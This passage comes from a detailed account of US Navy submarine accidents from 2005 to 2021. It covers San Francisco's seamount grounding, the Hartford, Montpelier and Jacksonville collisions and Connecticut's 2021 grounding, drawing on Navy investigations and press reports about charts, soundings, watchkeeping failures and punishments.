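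The boat carried another chart of the area, number 81023, from 1989. It had a dotted circle labelled "discolored water" within three miles of the planned track. During planning, the navigation supervisor took this chart out of a drawer, decided it was less detailed than E2202 and put it back. Nobody showed it to Mooney. He told the investigator that he expected his navigator to examine every available chart, and that he had not asked whether another one existed. The boat's digital navigation system also had a danger mark at the same spot, but no one on watch noticed it.

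The supervisor preferred chart E2202 because it had more soundings. But a chart with fewer soundings can still carry a crucial warning that the others lack, so the Navy required crews to compare charts.

That comparison depends on corrected charts. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which makes the military's charts, publishes changes in bulletins called notices to mariners. Each entry names a chart, a position and a change, and the crew marks the change on its own copy. When the crew plans a voyage, it checks the track against all the charts of the area and copies any nearby hazard onto the chart it will steer by, so that the watch can see every known danger in one place.

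According to Hamilton's sources, at least five notices, the latest from 2002, had described a large patch of muddy water about three miles south of the seamount, and San Francisco's crew had not entered them on the charts it was using. The crew also did not copy the circle from chart 81023 to chart E2202.

Updating charts is tedious. On 5 February 2005, NGA issued a notice telling mariners to add a danger circle where San Francisco had struck. The notice was 58 pages long and contained hundreds of changes worldwide, including four to chart 81023.

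Submarine force rules required five people to review the voyage plan and sign the charts to approve them: the captain, the executive officer, the navigator, the assistant navigator and the senior technician responsible for navigation. Each signer was personally liable, but the signatures did not need the objective quality evidence required within the SUBSAFE boundary. The navigation team could therefore sign chart E2202 without a record that anyone had plotted the ship's track on chart 81023.

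### Why discoloured water suggests a shoal

Deep ocean looks dark blue from above because very little sunlight returns to the surface. Over a shallow reef or summit, the bottom reflects some of the light, and the water looks paler or greener. Waves and currents can also stir up sediment in shallow places. Mud from a seabed 6,000 feet down would not reach the surface, so a muddy patch contradicts a chart showing that depth.

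A sailor who reports discoloured water may have seen plankton and has not measured the depth. Chartmakers therefore record the sighting without a depth, and a prudent navigator treats it as a possible shoal until a survey rules one out.

The sighting on chart 81023 dated from 1963, and the chartmakers had misplaced it about three miles south of the seamount. In 1999 a Landsat 7 image showed the seamount in its true position, probably rising to within 100 feet of the surface. McMichael reports that NGA did not know about the image. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2008) gives a harsher account, in which satellites spotted the seamount in 1999 and 2004 and NGA said it had no money to update the charts.

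Scientists had a second kind of satellite evidence. Rock is denser than water, so a seamount's gravity draws the sea towards it and the surface above it bulges slightly. Satellites with radar altimeters can measure the slope of the bulge. *Satellite Altimetry and the USS San Francisco accident*, a set of slides by Smith (2005), a scientist at the US ocean agency NOAA, gives the north-south slope near the discoloured-water mark as about 15 arc-seconds, or seven centimetres per kilometre. The slope is less than 10 arc-seconds over most of the Earth.

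Researchers had used such measurements to predict a depth of about 500 metres at the crash site. The soundings on the nautical chart had errors of more than 1,000 metres, according to a research proposal, *Improvement of Marine Gravity and Bathymetry* (2011). The prediction was still far too deep, since the boat struck at 160 metres. Smith considered the existing data too coarse for finding more seamounts, and thought that some 50,000 seamounts a kilometre tall remained undetected. He suggested using the data instead for a chart overlay warning of possibly mountainous areas, which would have marked the area of the crash.

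### The soundings

For the night of 7 January, Mooney ordered the watch to take a sounding and fix the boat's position every 15 minutes. At 33 knots, the speed Wright and colleagues give for the collision, the boat would have covered more than eight nautical miles between soundings.

At 06:45 the fathometer showed 832 fathoms, or 4,992 feet, beneath the keel. According to chart E2202, it should have shown between 7,200 and 7,800 feet. Nobody noted the discrepancy of at least 2,200 feet.

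This sounding came nearly five hours before the grounding, when the boat may have been 150 miles away, so it did not reveal the seamount. But it gave the crew good reason to distrust chart E2202. They could have slowed down, taken soundings more often and looked at the other charts.

At about 11:30 San Francisco was near the surface and fixed its position by satellite. The last sounding in the log, at 11:30, was 6,192 feet. The soundings had been getting shallower for an hour, but investigators considered them consistent with E2202. *Crippled Sub Challenged Crew's Skills* (Hamilton, 2005) reported a week later that the boat hit the seamount four minutes after submerging.

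Other accounts of the last sounding are less favourable to the crew. According to *CO Found Guilty* (2005), the admiral who disciplined Mooney concluded that a sounding minutes before the accident had not matched the charts in use. Hamilton's sources said the chart showed 1,000 fathoms and the fathometer less than 800. They said the team had apparently attributed the shallow readings to error, since a fathometer can be inaccurate at high speed. McMichael's figures are better evidence because they come from the released report and give a logged time and depth, but the accounts still conflict.

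On any of these accounts, the fathometer could have given little warning just before the collision. It measures the depth under the boat, not ahead of it, and Hamilton's sources described the side of the seamount as nearly a cliff. In four minutes at 33 knots, a boat travels just over two nautical miles. Active sonar aimed forward might have detected the seamount, but crews avoid using it because it reveals the boat's position.

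### The impact

The true top speed of San Francisco's class is classified. The Navy normally gives only "25+ knots", according to StrategyPage's *Submarines* (2005), and it blacked out the details of speed at the moment of impact. Press reports put it at about 30 knots or somewhat more. With the published figure of 33 knots, or 17 metres a second, and a displacement of about 7,000 tons, the energy of the moving boat was roughly

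½ × mass × speed² = ½ × 7,000,000 kg × (17 m/s)² ≈ 1.0 billion joules

At about 33 knots, the boat's kinetic energy would have been about 1 billion joules. That is about the energy in 240 kilograms of TNT, or what the boat would have gained by falling 48 feet through air. At 30 knots it would have been about 0.8 billion joules, and at 25 knots about 0.6 billion.

In messages to colleagues, reposted in *What Really Happened?* (2005), an admiral wrote that the boat slowed almost instantly from flank speed to 4 knots. At 4 knots it had less than 2 per cent of its original kinetic energy, so the bow, the rock and the surrounding water must have absorbed nearly all the rest.

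The crew had just started lunch when the boat stopped suddenly. The stop threw some sailors 20 feet or more before they hit something. Mooney flew across the table in the officers' dining room, and Senior Chief Danny Hager hit the instrument panel in the control room.

### Staying afloat

The collision shattered three of the four ballast tanks in the bow, by Hamilton's account, smashed the sonar dome and the sphere behind it, and buckled a bulkhead at the front of the boat. The pressure hull did not leak. SUBSAFE certifies that the hull can keep out the sea, not that it can survive hitting rock, so the lack of a leak does not by itself show how much the programme helped. The reactor, propulsion machinery and electrical system kept working.

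The crew ordered an emergency blow, and the blow system delivered the air. A ballast tank is open to the sea at the bottom, so it holds air only while its upper part is intact. Much of the air sent to the damaged forward tanks escaped into the ocean.

Hager, watching the depth gauge, reported 525 feet and no upward movement. Eventually the air in the undamaged rear tanks began to lift the boat, and it reached the surface within a few minutes. The emergency blow system had worked perfectly on Greeneville, where the crew did not need it, but the damage to San Francisco nearly kept it from saving the boat.

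The boat could still have sunk after surfacing. The forward tanks kept losing air, the bow sat low, and the stern rode so high that the propeller bobbed in and out of the water. The crew ran a low-pressure blower continuously to replace the escaping air. *Heroics Saved Sub* (2005) notes that the blower was rated only for intermittent use.

Engineers at NAVSEA, the command that runs SUBSAFE, wrote an emergency procedure for using the diesel engine as a backup blower if the first blower failed. According to *Heroics Saved Sub*, the crew ran the diesel and sent its exhaust into the forward tanks.

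San Francisco headed for Guam on the surface at about 8 knots. When the weather worsened on the evening of 9 January, Mooney moved the watch down from the exposed bridge and shut the hatches, because the boat had little buoyancy to spare if water came in from above. The boat needed two tugs to moor on 10 January because the damage had made it hard to steer.

### Joseph Ashley and the injured

Machinist's Mate 2nd Class Joseph Ashley, 24, from Akron, Ohio, was on watch in the engineering spaces. The impact threw him about 20 feet into a pump, and he struck his forehead. His shipmates stayed with him around the clock, and a crew member performed an emergency tracheotomy.

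When a helicopter came, the crew cut away railings to get Ashley's stretcher from the mess to the bridge hatch. The stretcher would not fit through the hatch, and waves were washing over the boat. Ashley died on 9 January with doctors at his side. The investigators called his head injury "inevitably fatal" and concluded that an earlier evacuation would not have saved him.

Sources give the number of injured as 97 or 98. The Navy's summary, reproduced in Marine Link's *USS San Francisco Investigation Completed* (2005), lists 97 besides Ashley, so the higher number almost certainly includes him. Medical staff treated 68 of the 97 aboard the submarine and sent the other 29 to the naval hospital in Guam, which kept three overnight. Twenty-three sailors were too badly hurt to stand watch on the way home.

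StrategyPage reported that a later Navy medical study found that 90 per cent of the crew had been injured and 15 per cent still had psychological problems months afterwards.

### Punishments and medals

Vice Admiral Jonathan Greenert, commander of the US 7th Fleet, removed Mooney from command on 12 February after a disciplinary hearing and gave him a letter of reprimand. On 22 March the squadron's commander also punished the executive officer, the navigator, three enlisted members of the navigation team and one other enlisted sailor, demoting some and giving others letters of reprimand.

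Three days later the Navy honoured 20 members of the crew for saving the boat and caring for the injured, according to articles in MaritimeQuest's *USS San Francisco SSN-711* record. The highest award, the Meritorious Service Medal, went to the boat's medical corpsman and a junior officer, who together had turned the mess into a trauma centre and treated more than 70 people. Hager received a commendation medal. Although injured, he had directed efforts to stabilise the boat and used the submarine's own tanks to build a temporary oxygen supply for the worst casualties.

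Greenert praised Mooney too, for his earlier record and for his leadership after the impact.

### Who was to blame

The Navy concluded that the grounding "would most likely have been avoided" if the crew had followed procedure and navigated prudently. The investigators said that even if the submarine had still run aground, the grounding would have been less severe and Ashley might have lived.

Greenert was less certain about the first part. In his endorsement of the report, he wrote that he found it hard "to conclude absolutely that grounding could have been avoided". The misplaced mark on chart 81023 partly supports his caution. The seamount was three miles north of the circle, so a crew that copied the circle onto E2202 and passed close to its north side could still have hit the mountain.

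The second part is better supported. A crew that had seen the mark would have had reason to limit its speed, and impact energy is proportional to the square of speed. At 15 knots, the boat would have struck with about a fifth of the energy it had at 33. Greenert also listed extra navigation watchstanders, a depth limit and more frequent soundings among the precautions Mooney could have taken.

Mooney has never disputed his responsibility. He told CBS News that his biggest failing was not having "a healthy skepticism on the accuracy of the charts". The Navy rejected the late transit order as an excuse, saying that a captain who lacks time to prepare should ask for more and that he must navigate safely even when his route comes from shore. One of Hamilton's sources had served on a submarine that narrowly avoided another uncharted seamount because the navigation team heeded the early warnings.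 NOAA's *CPC CyberFlash* (2005), a message from a NOAA captain to his officers, argued that a captain ought to foresee that a chart may be wrong, since surveyors know that charts only approximate the depth.

The case against the people ashore begins with chart E2202, which omitted the mountain. The investigators did not blame NGA, but they found that the omission "directly contributed to the grounding", according to CBS News, and recommended that soundings charts show all critical hazards. The headquarters had trusted the same chart and drawn a route that led straight at the mountain. A separate report found that the route "did not follow an optimal track". Ashley's father, Dan, a Navy veteran who forgave Mooney, told the AP that his son would still be alive if Navy officials had corrected the transit order.

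Money and priorities also played a part. Navy officials said the chart of the area had not been revised because the region mattered less after the Cold War. The Navy had based submarines at Guam since 2002 but concentrated its chart work on the shallow waters of the Middle East.

The squadron in Guam also knew that this crew had weaknesses. According to Wright and colleagues, inspectors found in January 2004 that the crew was not properly using its fathometer warning system or electronic voyage management system. A later Navy review faulted the squadron for not doing enough to correct known problems with the boat's open-ocean navigation. Since the Greeneville collision, the Navy had kept a few submarines in port after poor inspection results, but it allowed San Francisco to sail.

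The investigators called the crew's failures the sole cause, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding about the chart. Their conclusion makes sense only as a judgement about a commanding officer's duty, and by that standard Mooney was at fault. It is incomplete as an explanation of the accident, because a better chart or a different route would have kept the boat off the seamount even if the crew had made the same mistakes. A proper check by the crew would probably have prevented the accident too.

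### Charts, rules and a new bow

The Navy began briefing its submarine captains on voyage planning in February 2005 and set up a team to review every aspect of submarine navigation. New navigation rules followed in 2007. In July 2005 NGA agreed with the Navy's oceanographers, NOAA and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography to produce better predictions of ocean depth from satellite and ship data.

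In Guam, workers fitted a steel dome about 20 feet high over the damaged bow so that San Francisco could cross the Pacific to Puget Sound Naval Shipyard in Washington state. The Navy's preliminary estimate for repairs was $88 million. The Navy decided to save the boat because the reactor had new fuel, enough to last until about 2017.

USS Honolulu, a younger submarine of the same class, was about to retire because refuelling it would have cost an estimated $170 million. Navy NewsStand's *USS San Francisco Undocks With New Bow* (2008) reported that the shipyard cut off Honolulu's sonar sphere and forward ballast tanks, which weighed more than a million pounds, and attached them to San Francisco. Nobody had replaced the bow of an operational submarine before, according to a Navy spokeswoman quoted in HeraldNet's *Damaged sub's bow to be replaced*.

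The repair cost $134 million, according to the Kitsap Sun (2008). Smith told officials in 2005 that about $100 million would buy a satellite able to map many times more seamounts. San Francisco rejoined the fleet in 2009 and made its last deployment in 2016. It is now permanently moored in South Carolina, where the Navy uses it to train reactor operators.

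## The collisions of USS Hartford, USS Montpelier and USS Jacksonville, 2009 to 2013

At about 1 a.m. on 20 March 2009, the attack submarine USS Hartford collided with USS New Orleans in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage into the Persian Gulf. New Orleans was a 24,000-ton amphibious ship built to carry and land marines. Hartford was crossing the strait at periscope depth, and its crew knew that New Orleans was nearby.

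Two more American attack submarines hit other vessels over the next four years. USS Montpelier came up in front of a cruiser off Florida in October 2012, and USS Jacksonville lost a periscope in the Persian Gulf in January 2013. Nobody died in any of the three collisions.

The public knows more about the Hartford collision than the other two, although the Navy kept its investigation top secret until 2009 and then released only a heavily redacted copy. Navy Times obtained the copy first, according to the Arizona Daily Star, and a Connecticut newspaper followed within days. The Day's *Sub crew caused Hartford collision* lists the crew's errors but gives no ranges, speeds or bearings, so readers cannot use it to reconstruct the approach, as the Greeneville inquiries did for that submarine's collision.

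### Crossing the strait

Hartford was heading for Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates, its last stop before going home to Groton, Connecticut. The crew had spent 63 days at sea in crowded waters and had just finished an intense phase of operations. Vice Admiral Jay Donnelly, then commander of the submarine force, said in a speech reported by Scutro (2009) in *Admiral* that "everybody let down their guard" for one of the hardest parts of the deployment.

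The crossing was hard partly because a submarine's sail reaches almost to the surface at periscope depth, so a large ship cannot pass safely over it.

The captain, Commander Ryan Brookhart, had not prepared a comprehensive plan for the crossing and was not in the control room during it. Investigators counted about 30 tactical errors in the hour before the collision. The navigator was in the officers' dining room, taking an exam and listening to his iPod. The sonar supervisor kept leaving his station, and the sonar operators chatted for most of the hour. One sailor entered a false contact to "use up all of his sonar trackers for amusement". Each tracker follows one contact at a time, so filling them all with false contacts would leave none for a real ship. The officer in charge of the watch did not look through the periscope.

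Lax watchkeeping was normal aboard Hartford. The sailors steering the boat often slouched with one hand on the controls, and some took off their shoes. Sonar operators and radiomen left their stations for long periods, and someone had fitted speakers in the radio room to play music for the watch. The boat's leaders routinely saw such behaviour and did not immediately correct it. They also knew of five "sleepers", sailors who regularly nodded off on watch, and had disciplined none of them. Two of the five were on watch during the collision, but the investigators found no evidence that either was asleep.

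### What the crew knew about New Orleans

Hartford's crew detected New Orleans at close range before the collision, but they misread how fast its bearing was changing, recorded it as farther away than it was, and did not recognise it as a warship.

On a submarine, the first of those mistakes leads directly to the second. In the bearing-rate formula, halving the bearing rate doubles the estimated range. For example, a ship 3,000 yards away with a relative speed of 15 knots across the line of sight changes bearing by nearly 10 degrees a minute. An operator who reads 5 degrees a minute but uses the correct speed will place the ship at about 6,000 yards.

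Donnelly said that better technology would not have helped, because the crew knew that New Orleans and another ship were close. Several watchstanders had failed to recognise what the sensors were showing.

Greeneville's crew had made the same basic mistake with the Ehime Maru in 2001. In both cases the periscope was the remaining check, but Waddle searched too briefly and Hartford's officer did not look at all. A look might not have prevented Hartford's collision, which happened at night. The Day does not report the visibility or whether New Orleans was showing lights.

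The mistake happened under nearly opposite conditions on the two submarines. Greeneville had a captain who ran everything himself, a late schedule and a control room full of guests. Hartford had no guests, and its captain was not in the control room. Someone who blamed the 2001 collision on a forceful captain hurrying his crew would not have expected Hartford's.

Admiral John Harvey, who commanded the Navy's Fleet Forces Command, endorsed the investigation and wrote that correcting any one of nearly 30 errors "could have prevented this collision". These chances to prevent it were not independent, because the same habits had weakened all of them. A sonar supervisor who stays at his post can catch an operator's wrong range, and a captain in the control room can ask why nobody is at the periscope, but on Hartford both were absent at the same time.

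The investigators blamed "ineffective and negligent command leadership", and Donnelly blamed complacency. Fatigue after 63 days of hard operations may also have contributed, though neither Scutro nor The Day mentions it. Fatigue would not excuse the speakers or the false sonar contact.

### Damage to the two ships

The collision rolled Hartford about 85 degrees. When Brookhart reached the control room after the collision alarm, the periscopes would not rise and the bow planes, the forward diving planes that help drive a flooding boat upward, did not work. Fuel was leaking in the machinery room. Fifteen sailors had minor injuries, and all soon returned to duty, according to the American Forces Press Service (2009). The collision did not affect the nuclear propulsion plant.

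Hartford surfaced about 3,000 yards from New Orleans. The impact had partly torn the sail from the hull, and sailors needed wedges and a portable hydraulic jack to reach the top of the sail and see the damage. StrategyPage reported a leak in the sail. The sail is outside the pressure hull, but the crew climbs through a passage inside it to reach the bridge, and the shipyard later had to replace that passage.

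New Orleans had a 16-by-18-foot hole in its side, a ruptured fuel tank and damage inside two ballast tanks. None of its crew was hurt. NOAA's record of the spill, *USS New Orleans; Strait of Hormuz* (2009), estimates that the ship lost 25,000 gallons of marine diesel.

The ship cost $2.3 million to repair in Bahrain, while Hartford cost about $120 million. According to Evans (2009), a Navy press officer, Hartford made the month-long voyage from Bahrain to Connecticut on the surface and arrived on 21 May. The Navy presumably did not want to dive a boat in that condition. Hartford's repair contracts had reached $102.6 million by late 2009, and it did not return to duty until February 2011.

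### Who the Navy punished

The commander of the US Fifth Fleet appointed Captain Craig Kleint to investigate on 21 March, the day after the collision. His orders, which appear in the U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the Facts and Circumstances Surrounding the Collision* (2010), were to examine people and equipment, including radar, sonar, periscopes and control systems. The deadline moved from 6 April to 20 April and then to 27 April.

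Rear Admiral Michael Connor removed Brookhart from command on 14 April, and the Navy later began discharging him from the service. It also removed the chief of the boat, the submarine's senior enlisted sailor, and punished the executive officer, the navigator, the weapons officer and ten other sailors. The investigators found that New Orleans "bears no fault".

Ronald Steed, a retired captain who commanded a submarine squadron at Groton, told The Day that the Navy nearly always removes the captain because it holds him accountable for the boat's culture. He had seen boats become "a different organization" within six months of a new captain's arrival. If he is right, a deployment certification can go out of date quickly. Senior officers presumably certified Hartford's crew before the boat sailed. A weld changes only when it wears or someone works on it, and SUBSAFE has procedures for both,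 but nobody has to review a crew's certification when its captain starts to tolerate sleeping on watch.

Harvey recommended reviewing the requirements crews must meet before deploying, and Donnelly's command set out to find common themes in the submarine collisions since 2001.

### USS Montpelier and USS San Jacinto

On the afternoon of 13 October 2012, Montpelier was playing the attacker in an exercise off northeastern Florida. The aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman was training for a deployment, and the cruiser USS San Jacinto was one of two ships assigned to protect it.

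At about 3:30 p.m. the watch on San Jacinto's bridge saw the submarine rise to periscope depth directly ahead. A Navy official quoted by ABC News, in a report reproduced in Bubbleheads' *USS Montpelier collision* (2012), put the distance at 100 to 200 yards, while gCaptain reported less than 250 yards. The bridge crew ordered the engines into reverse. A ship moving at 15 knots covers 200 yards in about 24 seconds, far too little time to stop a cruiser.

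Nobody was hurt, and both vessels reached port under their own power. The cruiser's sonar dome, the pressurised housing on its bow, lost all its pressure. Defense Industry Daily wrote that the submarine looked surprisingly good, but that the Navy would have to be very sure its hull was sound before it went deep again. Published repair costs conflict, even within The National Interest, where *'Human Error' Caused a Navy Nuclear Attack Submarine to Smash* puts them at $81 million and *'Sir, a U.S. Nuclear Submarine and Cruiser Collided'* gives the damage as $43 million.

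The Navy removed Montpelier's captain, Commander Thomas Winter, on 4 January 2013. The Maritime Executive's *USS Montpelier Commanding Officer Relieved of Duty Following October Collision* (2013) reported that the Navy attributed the collision to human error, poor teamwork by the watch team, and Winter's failure to follow established procedures for operating at periscope depth. The investigators also found contributing factors at the headquarters that controlled the exercise.

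The investigation came out only in June 2014, more than a year after news organisations requested it. *Navy report blames sailors on sub for ship collision* (Reilly, 2014) notes that the investigators called the damage "extensive". According to *Navy*, HeraldNet's article on the released copy, the Navy had blacked out Montpelier's operating depth. San Jacinto was supposed to be hunting submarines, but the investigators found that it was not fully focused on the exercise because the carrier's flight operations had higher priority.

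Montpelier's crew must have expected warships nearby, because the exercise required them to attack a group of warships. It is unclear from the cause the Navy announced whether they thought San Jacinto was farther away than it was, as Greeneville's crew did with the Ehime Maru, or had lost track of it. Either way, the procedures for periscope depth are meant to catch the error before the boat comes up, and Winter did not follow them. The NTSB had cited the same failure in its finding on Greeneville.

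The role of headquarters more closely resembles its role in the San Francisco case, where officers ashore had drawn the submarine's route through a seamount. An exercise deliberately brings vessels together, and a submarine acting as the enemy has a reason to hide from the ships it must avoid, so the planners share responsibility for keeping the vessels apart.

### USS Jacksonville

At about 5 a.m. on 10 January 2013, Jacksonville's periscope struck another vessel, probably a fishing boat, in the Persian Gulf. Officials had called Hartford's collision, less than four years earlier, the first incident of its kind in the Gulf, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Navy vessels collide in Strait of Hormuz*.

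Jacksonville surfaced to see whether it had damaged the other vessel, which kept its course and speed and gave no sign of distress. The people aboard that vessel may not have noticed the impact. A patrol aircraft searched the area. According to Marine Technology News' *USS Jacksonville Strikes Vessel, No Injuries* (2013), the Navy announced that the damage seemed limited to one of the submarine's two periscopes, the reactor was safe and there was "no concern regarding watertight integrity".

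The public record of this accident consists mainly of press releases and short news reports. They show that Jacksonville was at periscope depth with a periscope raised when it collided with another vessel, so the visual check failed in the dark. It is less clear whether the crew heard the vessel on sonar and misjudged its range or never picked it out. A small fishing boat can be much harder to hear than a warship. Without knowing which happened, calling the collision a repeat of the Greeneville accident of 2001 would be a guess.

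Rear Admiral Phillip Sawyer removed the captain, Commander Nathan Sukols, and the executive officer, Lieutenant Commander Lauren Allen, after a disciplinary hearing in Bahrain on 10 February. The stated reason, according to Naval Today's *Commanding, Executive Officers of USS Jacksonville Relieved of Duties*, was loss of confidence in their ability to do their jobs, a standard phrase that does not identify an error. Sawyer also reviewed other crew members' actions, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Submarine officers fired after periscope hits boat* (2013). Removing Jacksonville's executive officer after a collision that broke a periscope was a harsher penalty than the admonishment Greeneville's executive officer received after a collision that killed nine people.

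## USS Connecticut, 2021

On 2 October 2021 the attack submarine USS Connecticut hit a seamount. Eleven of its crew reported injuries, and five years later the boat is still in a shipyard. In 2007, two years after San Francisco hit a seamount, the Navy had already gathered its submarine navigation rules into one manual and created a formal way for captains to limit how fast and how deep a watch may go.

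Rear Admiral Christopher Cavanaugh investigated with a team of 13, who interviewed 34 people. In *Command Investigation of the Apparent Striking of a Submerged Object*, Cavanaugh (2021) concluded that the grounding was preventable. The Navy declassified the report the following April but blacked out most of the soundings, the depth and speed limits the captain had set, the results of the crew's main inspection and nearly all details of the damage. It also blacked out the findings on the impact itself, so the public does not know how deep the boat was when it hit.

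### The rules written after San Francisco

The Submarine Operations Manual replaced guidance that had been scattered across several documents. It names three basic causes of submarine groundings: a hazard that is not on the chart, a crew that is wrong about the boat's position, and a series of mistakes that takes the boat into a charted hazard. The manual requires navigators to check the pedigree of every chart, meaning the quality and age of the surveys behind it.

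The submarine force also created the commanding officer's safe operating envelope after incidents in which crews had not been cautious enough. The captain sets a maximum speed and depth for an area, and the officer of the deck may operate within those limits without asking him. The envelope also includes two soundings, yellow and red, at which the watch must act.

A yellow sounding is the least depth the crew should ever expect beneath the keel. It is what the fathometer would show if the boat passed over the shallowest part of the area at the greatest depth the captain allows. A red sounding is half the yellow or 100 fathoms (600 feet), whichever is less:

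yellow = shallowest charted depth − greatest depth allowed

red = the smaller of (yellow ÷ 2) and 100 fathoms

Suppose a captain allows the watch to go down to 600 feet, or 100 fathoms, where the shallowest charted water is 400 fathoms. The yellow sounding is 400 − 100 = 300 fathoms. The red sounding is half the yellow, up to a maximum of 100 fathoms, so here it is 100. If the shallowest charted water were 250 fathoms, yellow would be 150 and red 75. When the fathometer shows yellow, the watch takes steps listed in the manual. When it shows red, the boat is too close to the bottom and the officer of the deck must act at once.

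These limits come from the chart, but they can still help the crew detect a mountain that the chart omits. A sounding below the yellow limit means either the boat is deeper than the captain allowed or the water is shallower than the chart shows.

The crew's warning time depends on the slope and the boat's speed. In the first example above, a boat travelling level at 24 knots (about 40 feet a second) towards an even 30-degree slope would hit it about 77 seconds after the yellow sounding and 26 seconds after the red. At 10 knots, the crew would have about three minutes after the yellow and one minute after the red.

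The quartermaster also runs a more sensitive test, adding each sounding to the boat's own depth and comparing the total with the charted depth. In water shallower than 1,000 fathoms, he must report a difference of more than 10 per cent.

### A route nobody reviewed

Connecticut is one of three Seawolf-class submarines, and its home port is Bremerton, Washington. It was heading towards Okinawa for a humanitarian evacuation ordered by Task Force 74, the headquarters that controls submarines in the western Pacific. The Navy blacked out the details of the evacuation. It says only that the grounding happened in international waters in the Indo-Pacific region, while Soule (2026), in *USS Connecticut, after crashes, bedbugs and polar bear encounters, nears return*, puts it off China's southeast coast.

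About 21 hours before the impact, the captain, Commander Cameron Aljilani, met seven of his officers and senior sailors to plan the voyage. The navigator is not on the list of those present. The operations officer led the meeting, which settled on a speed of 16 knots. Aljilani later decided to go faster without involving him. The Navy blacked out the new speed in the narrative, but it is almost certainly the "speed of 24 knots" that Cavanaugh mentions in his opinion on the boat's equipment.

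A boat moving at 24 knots has more than twice the energy it has at 16. The crew also reported that the aft of Connecticut's two fathometers worked poorly above 16 knots. The forward one had been giving trouble throughout the deployment and did not work in deep water. According to the Navy's technical manual, the aft fathometer should work normally at 24 knots with up to 1,400 fathoms under the keel. Technicians who tested the system in Guam after the accident found nothing wrong with it. The crew had apparently come to regard losing bottom soundings at high speed as normal.

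Aljilani had approved a formal navigation plan shortly before the voyage. For the trip towards Okinawa, however, the assistant navigator had the watch draw a temporary route in the Voyage Management System, the boat's electronic chart. The software checks temporary routes for hazards less thoroughly than formal tracks and does not require anyone to approve them. The manual therefore allows temporary routes only on boats that have their own procedure for reviewing them, and Connecticut had no such procedure.

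Aljilani approved the route verbally without studying it and later described it to investigators as his "commander's intent". Quartermasters adjusted the line during their watches, as Aljilani expected, although the manual forbids this. Cavanaugh considered the choice of a temporary route a significant contributor to the grounding because it kept the captain, the navigator and the assistant navigator from applying their experience to the plan.

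The route crossed unsurveyed areas. The electronic chart could shade the surveyed areas, and the navigator's standing orders required the crew to turn that feature on, but neither he nor Aljilani knew that the system held this information. Aljilani also wrongly believed that a classified chart product made for submerged navigation covered the area.

The assistant navigator did know about the shading but did not use it. He told investigators that a message from Task Force 74 had led him to believe that the soundings were "excellent" and the water deeper than charted. The commander of the Seventh Fleet later ordered an immediate accuracy check of every such message, which may mean that the commander doubted this one. San Francisco's crew had also taken reassurance from a headquarters ashore.

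The crew failed to identify or properly mark at least ten charted hazards near where the boat struck. Two of them were charted depths shallower than the maximum depth Aljilani had set for the watch. The boat also passed two marks for underwater dangers and five patches of discoloured water, the kind of warning San Francisco's crew had missed. The officer of the deck knew of these seven marks and told investigators that he usually expected a plan to enclose such hazards in "stay out" areas. Aljilani said he would normally have provided these areas, but that he expected the watch to steer around the hazards even without them.

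The ten hazards did not include the seamount that Connecticut hit, but they mattered because a boat close to several hazards is in restricted waters. There, the crew must bring in a modified piloting party, extra watchstanders who concentrate on navigation. Aljilani and his navigation team had classed the passage as open ocean, so the quartermaster navigated with the ordinary watch.

### The watch before the impact

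Times below are in Coordinated Universal Time (Z), which the Navy used to log events. The watch on duty when the submarine ran aground took over at 23:30 on 1 October, with the boat's chief engineer as officer of the deck.

The quartermaster tried to take soundings at 01:15, 01:45 and 02:00 and got none. Each time, he failed to take the steps that the captain's standing orders required. The executive officer, who was standing in for the captain until 03:23, did not question the plan or notice the watch's errors.

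The quartermaster noticed one of the unmarked hazards near the route and drew a red "stay out" area around it. At 04:24, almost two hours before the impact, the assistant navigator ordered him to delete it. The quartermaster did so and could not later remember being given a reason. According to the Seventh Fleet endorsement that the U.S. Navy released with the report, the assistant navigator said the area was in the wrong layer of the electronic chart. He never checked that the quartermaster had redrawn it in the right layer, and he did not tell the captain or the navigator about the hazard.

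Cavanaugh called this the assistant navigator's most egregious failure. Leaving the area on the chart would have required the officer of the deck to call the modified piloting party, though it would not have shown anyone the seamount. With more people on navigation, somebody might have been free to watch the fathometer. Finding and avoiding hazards that the planners should have marked kept the quartermaster too busy to operate it in the correct mode.

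At 05:00 the captain and most of his senior people attended the daily operations briefing, led by the boat's operational safety officer. Under the manual, a captain may ask this officer to check independently whether the crew is carrying out a plan safely, but Aljilani had not wanted him to.

About an hour before the impact, the watch found significant errors in the safe operating envelope. Cavanaugh thought Aljilani or the officer of the deck should have slowed down at that point and reconsidered the whole plan. Aljilani instead approved a new envelope without involving the navigator. The Navy blacked out both sets of limits, so outsiders cannot tell what the errors were or whether the fathometer reached a yellow or red sounding before the boat struck.

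From 05:18 to 05:40, the fathometer's trace of depth over time disagreed with the chart. At 05:30 the quartermaster told the officer of the deck that a sounding did not match. He told investigators that he then got three matching soundings in a row and reported them at 05:35, but he did not log them, and the trace disagreed with the chart until 05:40. Neither man reviewed the trend. The watch consulted the assistant navigator about mismatched soundings, but he did not investigate the cause thoroughly.

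The bottom then began to rise quickly. The officer of the deck saw this on the fathometer's trace and asked whether the instrument had "spiked", meaning given a false reading. He had some reason to doubt it after months of trouble with the boat's sounding equipment. The display also gave a digital figure for the depth under the keel, which stayed large and steady, with no alarm, while the trace showed the water getting shallower. Cavanaugh attributed this to the display's "coasting" algorithm. Coasting usually means continuing from earlier readings when new ones are weak or missing, which would explain the steady number.

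At 06:16 the officer of the deck, the quartermaster and an off-duty navigation supervisor who had come into the control room discussed switching the fathometer to a "non-secure" mode to get a better sounding. The officer of the deck intended to call the captain for permission, presumably because the change would make the boat easier to detect, but the captain's standing orders did not require it. The officer told investigators that the shallow soundings worried him but that he saw no need for aggressive action, and he did not consider slowing down.

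He brought the boat up at an angle of only one degree because the crew was finishing field day, its regular cleaning session. The diving officer, who supervises the sailors steering the boat, did not know about the soundings. At about 06:18 the sonar supervisor noticed a trace near the bow and classified it as marine life. The boat then hit the seamount.

At 24 knots, Connecticut would have covered about 1,600 yards in the last two minutes. By then, slowing down and climbing steeply might have made the impact less severe without preventing it. The crew had better chances to avoid the grounding earlier, as the trace first did not match the chart an hour before the impact, when the boat was about 24 nautical miles away at that speed. Cavanaugh wrote that prudent decisions and adherence to standards in planning, on watch or in managing risk "could have prevented" the grounding. "Could" seems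 right because the seamount was uncharted, and even a crew that followed every rule would have had to find it in time. A crew moving slowly, with extra people watching the fathometer, would have had a good chance of doing so.

### Reaching the surface

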